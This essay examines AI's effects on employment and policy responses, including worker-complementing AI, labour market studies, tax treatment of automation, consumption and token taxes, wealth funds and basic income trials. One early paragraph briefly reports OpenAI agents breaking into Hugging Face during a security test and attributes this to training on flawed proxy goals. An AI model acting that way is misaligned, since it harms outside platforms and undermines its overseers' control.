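The case for pro-worker AI also assumes that AI is not reliable enough to work alone. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that an automation tool has to be right almost all the time, while a tool that advises an expert can be useful even if it makes mistakes, because the expert can catch them. Their examples of failure include an AI-run vending machine that gave away PlayStations and stocked live fish.

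This premise is weaker than it was in February 2026. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Acemoglu told Cowen that models had advanced faster than he expected when he made his forecasts in 2023 and 2024, but said the applications businesses need have developed "pretty sluggishly". In his July essay, as translated in Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), he still expects AI to be able to take over less than 5 percent of work in the next ten years.

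AI has become more capable, but it still isn't trustworthy. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In his exchange with Gans, Acemoglu treats such incidents as signs of "distorted intelligence", which results from training systems to pursue measures that don't capture what people want. Employers have good reason to keep a person in charge of agents like these.

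But keeping a person in charge does not preserve everyone's job. If one programmer can check the work of five agents, a company may need far fewer programmers, even if it doesn't trust any of the agents to work unchecked. The remaining programmers might be paid more because the company depends on their judgment. The agents' unreliability therefore protects some experts for a while, but it protects beginners much less, because experts often had to check their work anyway.

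### What the employment data show

Policymakers who can't predict AI's effects can at least measure them. One of the best workplace studies is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. A large software company gave its customer-support agents an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats, which they could ignore. The company introduced it in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who didn't yet, across 5,172 agents. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour. The least experienced agents gained the most. With the assistant, agents two months into the job did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

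This is expertise-leveling, since the assistant had learned from past conversations what the best agents tend to say. AI helped the beginners among these workers, but payroll records from the wider American economy suggest that it is bad for beginners. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used monthly data from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to compare workers of different ages in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed, or 16 percent in a version updated later that year. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew, and pay barely changed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate work, not to help them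 do it.

Both results can hold for the same tool. Suppose a support center employs 100 agents and each becomes 15 percent more productive. If the number of customers stays the same, 87 agents can now do the work. Support centers have high turnover, so the manager can eliminate the other 13 jobs by leaving vacancies unfilled. The agents who stay have a useful tool, and the people who lose are applicants who are never hired and so never appear in the workplace study. If better service attracted enough new customers, the center would hire more beginners instead. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen suggest that the difference between age groups also arises because AI is better at replacing knowledge from books than knowledge gained through years of practice.

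Evidence from Denmark is less alarming. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, teachers and customer-support staff, and matched their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had spread widely but had not changed earnings or hours, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. Users saved about 3 percent of their working time. About 8 percent of workers had new tasks because of AI, though not always tasks that would earn them higher pay. Some teachers, for example, now had to check whether pupils had used a chatbot for their homework.

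The American and Danish studies disagree less than they seem to, because an average over workers of all ages can stay flat while openings for beginners shrink, particularly if the survey covers people who already have jobs. The American finding may also partly reflect hiring by technology companies, which employ many young people in occupations exposed to AI. These companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compare workers within the same firm and check their results without technology companies, which answers much of this objection but can't exclude every other cause. Both studies mostly measure the effects of chatbots, before companies had agents that could do a day's work. On this evidence, a government should watch entry-level hiring more closely than average wages and be wary of trials that follow only the people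 an employer has kept.

### Using public money and worker voice

Governments can influence AI without defining it for the whole economy by starting in sectors where they are already the customer. In 2023, the United States spent $4.9 trillion on health care, and government insurance programs, mainly Medicare and Medicaid, paid 43 percent of it. Public money covers 92 percent of spending on schools. Acemoglu and colleagues propose that agencies set goals for AI that supports nurses and teachers and buy tools that meet those goals. Medicare could also pay for more care by nurse practitioners who use AI.

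There is a precedent for changing technology this way. After a 2009 law offered hospitals money to adopt electronic health records and penalized those that did not, the share of hospitals using them rose from about 10 percent to nearly all in less than a decade. This partly answers Smith, who found no case in *Power and Progress* of a government or union pushing a company onto a different technological path. But the law shows only that public money can speed up adoption, not that it can make a technology better for workers, and many doctors complain that the records gave them more typing. Paying for AI-assisted nurse practitioners would also be a form of leveling. It might be excellent for patients and nurses, but doctors would face more competition, and the American Medical Association has for decades resisted letting nurse practitioners do more. Acemoglu and colleagues accept this conflict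 and want to loosen the licensing rules that keep such workers out.

Research grants avoid some of these disputes. The US government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, and Acemoglu and colleagues would use some of this funding to study how people and AI can work well together. This matters because a person and an AI system working together sometimes do worse than either would alone. They suggest competitive prizes to avoid continued support for bad ideas, but doubt that American politics would tolerate many publicly funded failures. They also say that the government has too few AI experts to do any of this well.

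Workers can help identify which uses of AI complement them, because they know which parts of their jobs it would improve. Acemoglu and colleagues note that Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them time, but went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, which threatened the skill they sell. The agreement that ended the strike let writers use AI with the studio's consent but barred studios from requiring it. Studios also had to tell writers when they gave them AI-generated material, and could not treat that material as a writer's work when deciding credit. The contract regulated how studios used AI, not how it was developed, so there was no need to predict what later models would do.

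Few workers have that kind of leverage, because only about 6 percent of American private-sector employees belong to a union. *Employment Outlook 2023*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, urges governments to support collective bargaining and consultation with workers over AI. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, expects generative AI to transform more jobs than it eliminates and also wants employers, unions and governments to manage the change together. But a union represents its current members first and might accept a deal that protects those members while employers hire fewer newcomers.

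### Does the tax code favor machines?

Taxes can steer every employer at once. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimate that the United States taxed labor at about 25 percent, including payroll and income taxes, and equipment and software at about 5 percent. The tax on equipment had fallen largely because Congress repeatedly let firms deduct the cost of equipment from taxable profits sooner.

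A tax gap this large can lead a firm to automate even when the machine costs society more than the worker. Suppose a worker would do a job for $100 and a machine would do it for $110, before tax. If tax adds 25 percent to the cost of the worker and 5 percent to the cost of the machine, the firm compares $125 with $115.50 and buys the machine. If both rates were 15 percent, it would compare $115 with $126.50 and hire the worker. In a model by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, cutting taxes on labor and raising taxes on capital to their optimal rates would raise employment by 4.02 percent.

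Evidence from actual tax changes, however, suggests that tax breaks for equipment can increase employment. In *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, E. Mark Curtis, Daniel Garrett, Eric Ohrn and colleagues (2021) studied what American factories did when Congress let them write off equipment faster. They compared factories in industries whose equipment normally takes many years to write off, which benefited most from the change, with factories in other industries. The factories that benefited more bought more equipment and employed more people, particularly in production, though wages did not rise. Cheaper equipment had lowered their costs, so they expanded. On this evidence, ending fast write-offs to protect workers could eliminate some of their jobs.

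The two papers don't directly contradict each other because they address different questions. Curtis and colleagues find that a tax break for equipment does not reduce employment. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo ask whether a different mix of taxes would increase it. That might still be true, because the revenue given up through the tax break could instead pay for a cut in payroll taxes. Factory equipment is also a poor guide to AI, since a new press needs an operator but software that answers customers' questions may not.

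Congress has since moved further from what Acemoglu wants. A July 2025 law permanently lets firms deduct the full cost of most new equipment and purchased software in the first year, and restored the immediate deduction for research done in the United States, including software development. Firms can already deduct wages in the year they pay them, so the new rule treats machines and workers alike in the tax on profits. The remaining tax gap between them comes mostly from payroll taxes. Employers and employees each pay 7.65 percent of most wages, and no similar tax applies to software.

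Cutting payroll taxes is therefore a better way to close the gap than slowing write-offs, especially for AI. Many firms pay for AI by subscription or by use, and they can deduct those fees immediately whatever the rules for equipment. Slower write-offs would affect them only indirectly, by making data centers more expensive. A payroll tax cut would make people cheaper to employ compared with any kind of AI and, like the wage subsidy Smith prefers, would not require officials to judge products. But payroll taxes fund Social Security and part of Medicare, so the government would have to replace that revenue.

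## Redistributing the gains

Even a government that steers AI well will need to compensate people who lose out. How much money it must redistribute depends on how far AI reduces workers' share of income and how much AI grows the economy.

### How much money would workers need?

In September 2026, economists at the AI company Anthropic, including Anton Korinek and Chad Jones, published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. By 2030, AI has raised American GDP by 1.6 percent in their modest scenario, 8.3 percent in the middle one and 32.4 percent in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, the labor share falls from 60 percent to 45.2 percent and unemployment reaches 11.9 percent.

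Suppose the economy would produce $100 without AI, and workers would get $60 of it. In the extreme scenario, it produces about $132, and workers get 45.2 percent of that, which is still about $60. Owners of capital get the whole gain, going from $40 to about $73.

Workers' total stays at $60, but a large part of it shifts from one group of workers to another. Without AI, managers, professionals, salespeople and office staff would have earned about $37 of it. They lose almost $12 of that through lower pay and lost jobs, while care aides, cooks, builders and drivers gain about as much because their labor has become relatively scarce. To restore the first group's income, the government would have to transfer roughly 9 percent of GDP, about what it spends on Social Security and Medicare together.

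The steady total also depends on how readily investors supply more machines and data centers when returns rise, which nobody has measured. Anthropic's economists assumed a fairly strong response because companies can build computing capacity within a year or two. If the response is much weaker, GDP in the extreme scenario rises by only 21.3 percent and the labor share falls to 41.2 percent, which leaves workers with about $50. With unlimited capital, they get about $70.

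Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, thinks the need for redistribution may be small. Tabarrok (2026), in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, assumes that without AI the economy would grow 2 percent a year per person and workers would keep 60 percent of it. If AI raises growth to g, then after ten years workers as a group are no worse off as long as their share is at least

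60% × (1.02 / (1 + g))^10.

At 5 percent growth, the labor share can fall to about 45 percent before workers lose anything, and at 10 percent growth it can fall to 28 percent. If the share falls further, workers need a transfer equal to their loss. Tabarrok applies this to three views of AI. The last column of the table, calculated from those figures, compares the transfer with capital owners' gains.

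| View of AI | Growth per year | Labor share after ten years | Transfer needed, as a share of GDP | Transfer as a share of owners' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic, following Acemoglu | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% | About 70% |
| Optimistic, with many new tasks | 4.1% | 51.4% | None | None |
| Very fast progress, following Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% | About 9% |

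Compensation is therefore hardest when AI is mediocre. In the pessimistic case, if transfers lost more than about 30 cents of each dollar, owners could not fully compensate workers without being worse off than if AI had never arrived. Acemoglu and Johnson call this kind of technology "so-so automation", and it gives a government more reason to steer AI toward uses that complement workers. Anthropic's economists describe a similar case, in which GDP rises by 7.2 percent and restoring the income of office and professional workers takes a transfer equal to 84 percent of that rise.

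Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, concedes that a steady total does not protect every worker, but argues that 9 percent of GDP overstates the problem. Over ten years, many accountants would retire and young people would train as nurses instead, though Tabarrok admits that this would not help much by 2030. The government could also replace some taxes on wages with taxes on consumption, but this would not help people without wages, who would still need payments.

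Tabarrok's precedents for large transfers are American unemployment benefits, which reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and Britain's compensation of slaveowners after abolition, which cost roughly 5 percent. Neither transfer was permanent, and Britain's went to people with political influence, while the people they had enslaved got nothing.

All these estimates assume that somebody buys the extra output. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that Anthropic's model calculates GDP from what the economy can produce. If laid-off workers cut their spending, the economy could produce less than that, leaving less to share.

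### Why tax consumption first?

Rich countries raise most of their tax revenue from labor, so a falling labor share would shrink that revenue just as more people needed help. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) considers what could replace the lost revenue. Korinek held an unpaid advisory post at Anthropic when the paper appeared, though Anthropic had no input into the analysis.

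They recommend taxing consumption while people still consume most of what the economy produces. A constant consumption tax at rate t works like a tax of t/(1+t) on wages plus a one-time tax at the same rate on the wealth people already have. A 25 percent sales tax, for example, takes a fifth of whatever people spend, whether the money came from a job, a dividend or an inheritance. It therefore keeps raising revenue when income moves from workers to owners.

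The sales tax also doesn't penalize saving. Suppose someone invests $100 at 5 percent for 30 years and ends up with $432. The sales tax takes a fifth of what the money can buy, whether they spend the $100 now or the $432 later. A 40 percent tax on each year's return would leave them with $243, which is 44 percent less, so people would have less reason to invest.

A sales tax alone takes the largest share of income from poor people, because they spend nearly all of it. Korinek and Lockwood combine the tax with an equal payment to everyone. With a 20% tax and a $10,000 payment, a person who spends $20,000 a year pays $4,000 in tax and gains $6,000 overall, while someone who spends $200,000 pays $40,000 and loses $30,000 overall.

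Governments can also tax economic rent, meaning any return above the minimum an investor would have accepted. Owners of land and radio spectrum earn rent, as do monopolies that keep prices high. Taxing rent doesn't harm production, as Korinek and Stiglitz noted of land, but rent is hard to identify. An AI company's huge profit might be rent, or it might be the reward investors needed for risking money on several companies, most of which failed.

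Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, disagree with taxing consumption first. They expect nearly all income to go eventually to the owners of the computers and robots that AI needs, and they favor giving everyone a share of that capital or paying a UBI out of taxes on it. A consumption tax reaches rich owners only when they spend, and until then they can use their wealth to gain more wealth or influence.

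Korinek and Lockwood accept a version of this argument for a more distant future, in which AI systems, or a few owners who already have all they want, reinvest most of what the economy produces. People then consume too little of it for a consumption tax to reach the rest, so the government has to tax AI capital directly. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree. If the government takes a fraction τ each year, what people consume in year t is proportional to τ(1−τ)^t, so a higher tax gives them more now but slows growth. In the simplest version of the model, the best rate is

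τ = 1 − β,

where β is how much people value next year's consumption compared with this year's. If β is 0.96, the government should take 4 percent of AI capital a year. The answer depends on how much people mind consuming less now so that richer people can consume more later. With another standard assumption about this and a 20 percent return on AI capital, the best rate is about 11 percent. All of this supposes that the government would still use the money for its people, which Drago and Laine doubt.

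### Taxes on robots, computing power and tokens

In February 2017, Bill Gates suggested that a robot that takes a worker's job should pay about as much tax as the worker did. The same month, the European Parliament called for laws on robotics but rejected a tax on robot owners to retrain displaced workers. Later that year, South Korea's government moved to cut its tax credit for investment in automation by up to 2 percentage points. This would only reduce a subsidy, but newspapers called it the first robot tax. The economist Lawrence Summers objected to Gates's proposal, arguing that no government can say which machines should count, since airline check-in kiosks and word processors replaced workers too.

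Korinek and Lockwood regard taxes on robots and computing power as taxes on capital, which discourage investment and make sense mainly in the distant future they describe. They are more favorable to a token tax, a tax on the units of text or data that an AI model processes, but they would charge it to consumers as part of an ordinary sales tax and exempt businesses.

The exemption matters because a tax on business inputs can build up. If a software company, the bank that buys its product and the grocer that uses the bank all pay tax on tokens, the grocer's customers pay all three taxes in the price of their groceries. The tax analyst Adam Michel makes this objection in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* and adds that such taxes would not raise enough revenue. One optimistic forecast puts AI spending at $1.4 trillion next year, and even a tax that took all of it would not cover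 the federal deficit.

In Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*, Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, argues that employers pay social security contributions for workers but not for AI. He proposes that businesses pay a tax on AI tokens that starts low and rises gradually. Korinek and Lockwood instead ask how to raise money at the least cost to the economy, though they accept that a tax on automation can also steer technology as long as redistribution is costly. Rajan's tax is a form of steering, but an imprecise one, because it would tax a nurse's diagnostic assistant at the same rate as a chatbot that replaces a clerk. A payroll tax cut would also narrow the gap between taxes on workers and taxes on AI, without making useful AI more expensive.

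*Broadening the Gains from Generative AI*, a 2024 staff paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), also advised against special taxes on AI because they could slow productivity growth. It recommended stronger taxes on capital income in general, including corporate profits and capital gains, and reconsidering tax breaks that encourage firms to replace people. This differs from Korinek and Lockwood's advice, but a government could follow much of both by focusing its taxes on rents. With an ordinary profits tax, officials also don't have to decide which products count as AI.

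### Who would pay, and how much would people get?

Several proposals for redistributing the gains from AI cover both the source of the money and who would receive it. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the University of Oxford published *The Windfall Clause* in 2020. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an "American Equity Fund" in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Andrew Yang centered his campaign for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination on a universal basic income. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a public AI fund in June 2026.

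| Proposal | Source of the money | Size | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | AI companies' profits, if they become enormous | Nothing until a company's profits pass a threshold | People anywhere in the world |
| Altman's fund | Yearly tax of 2.5% on the value of large companies and private land | About $13,500 a year each after a decade, by Altman's estimate | American adults |
| Yang's UBI | A 10% value-added tax and other revenue | $12,000 a year each | American adults |
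| Sanders's fund | One-time tax of 50% of the stock of large AI companies | Over $1,000 a year each at first | Everyone in the United States |

A windfall clause is a company's advance promise to give away part of its profits above a very high threshold. Under the illustrative rates used by O'Keefe and colleagues, a company gives nothing from profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between that level and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything beyond. If world output were $100 trillion, a company that made $2 trillion in profit would give $209 billion, with $9 billion coming from the second band and $200 billion from the third. That is about $26 each for 8 billion people. If it went only to the poorest 700 million, they would get about $300 each, which would matter a great deal to someone living on $2 a day.

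Companies might agree to such a clause because it costs them nothing today, but they would have a reason to escape it once they owed money. In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit. In 2025 it replaced the cap with ordinary shares, though the nonprofit kept about a quarter of the company. A binding contract would be harder to undo, but it would not cover rivals that didn't sign one.

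Korinek and Lockwood see windfall clauses and public wealth funds as insurance. Both would pay out little if AI has little effect on the economy and a lot if AI transforms it, which is when wage taxes would raise the least. Governments and companies therefore have to set them up before anyone knows which will happen.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill would take the public's stake at once, whereas Altman's tax, which companies could pay in shares, would take about ten years to transfer a fifth of each company. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion, and 5 percent of that is $350 billion a year. A public commission would also vote the shares and could block company decisions, so the government could use the fund to steer AI as well as redistribute the gains.

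A surprise tax on existing wealth cannot discourage people from having built it, but Korinek and Lockwood consider such taxes impractical, partly because investors would fear another one. Sanders' bill also has other problems. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) notes that it covers any company with AI revenue of at least $200 million a year, and that companies would have to hand over half of any new shares, including those they issue to pay staff. A public stake has support on the right too. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*, Vice President JD Vance said President Trump favors one, but prefers "pre-distribution" to giving away cash.

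The companies have been less specific. In April 2026, OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund for every citizen, partly seeded by AI companies. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also suggested higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, and possibly taxes on automated labor. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

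Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. At about 5 percent, the government would give people investment accounts, which could hold shares in AI companies, and insure workers against having to take worse-paid jobs. At about 10 percent, it would extend unemployment benefits and could regulate how fast firms displace workers. The plan is least definite for unemployment above historical peaks, when people would depend on it most. Anthropic lists possible measures for that case, including UBI, wealth funds and taxes on tokens, but says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies".

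None of these funds could soon pay for a basic income that people could live on. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner estimate in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) that giving every American $15,000 a year, slightly below the poverty line for a single person, would cost over $5 trillion. That is nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defense and interest. A fund that paid out 5 percent a year would need about $100 trillion to cover this cost, or 14 times what Sanders expects to collect.

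Acemoglu and Johnson object that much of the money spent on a UBI would go to people who do not need it. If a UBI replaced existing benefits, it would move money from poor households to middle-income ones. Extended unemployment insurance costs far less, but it does not cover young people who have never been hired. A UBI would cover them, and no official would have to decide whether AI caused someone's hardship.

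### What cash trials can and cannot show

The largest American trial of regular cash payments suggests that people given money work slightly less. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman helped fund, gave 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, beginning in late 2020. It gave 2,000 similar people $50 a month for comparison. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that the larger payment reduced the share of people working or looking for work by 2 percentage points. Recipients worked about 1.3 hours less a week and did not find better jobs. Their yearly income from other sources was about $1,500 lower than the comparison group's, but with the payments they were still roughly $10,000 a year better off. They spent more on food, rent and transport.

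A permanent national payment could have larger or smaller effects than the trial's. People who know that the money will stop in three years have good reason not to leave a career. But some may use those years to study or look after a baby, and permanent payments would give them less need to do so all at once. The trial's money came from outside, so nobody's taxes rose to pay for it. 1,000 people spread over two states are also too few to change rents, wages or what their neighbors think about not working.

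Evidence from Alaska counters some of these doubts. Since 1982, the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce the share of Alaskans with jobs, though the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Extra spending in local shops may have created jobs that offset any tendency to work less. But the dividend is usually $1,000 to $2,000 a year, close to what Sanders's fund would pay at first and far too little to live on.

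### Would voters support it?

Americans seem willing to help people displaced by AI but would rather give them jobs than cash. In a 2025 survey reported by Dynan and colleagues, Ramamurti asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work and there were "plenty of goods and services", and then asked, "What's the best way to make sure people have income?" Thirty-nine percent chose a guaranteed public job program, and 31 percent chose "a universal monthly cash payment to every adult (UBI)". Only 6 percent wanted no general help, and 24 percent were unsure. Younger people leaned further toward the job program.

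UBI did better in Ramamurti's poll than direct income support did in the Blue Rose poll, where 17 percent chose it. The polls asked different questions, and Ramamurti's respondents had to imagine a world with very few ordinary jobs left. Even so, more of them chose public jobs than cash. On another question, 67 percent said that a future where most people had no traditional job would be "mostly a bad thing".

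A government could offer people public jobs. Dynan and colleagues suggest jobs caring for children and older people, because many of these jobs need little equipment or special training and the people receiving care would value the work. In the 1930s, two federal programs each employed about 3 million Americans, when the labor force was about 50 million.

How a government pays for benefits also affects whether voters defend them. Social Security has lasted partly because people believe they earned their benefits by working. Dynan and colleagues warn that large payroll tax cuts would weaken that belief, even if other revenue kept benefits the same. Cutting payroll taxes to encourage hiring could therefore make one of the government's most popular transfers easier to cut later.
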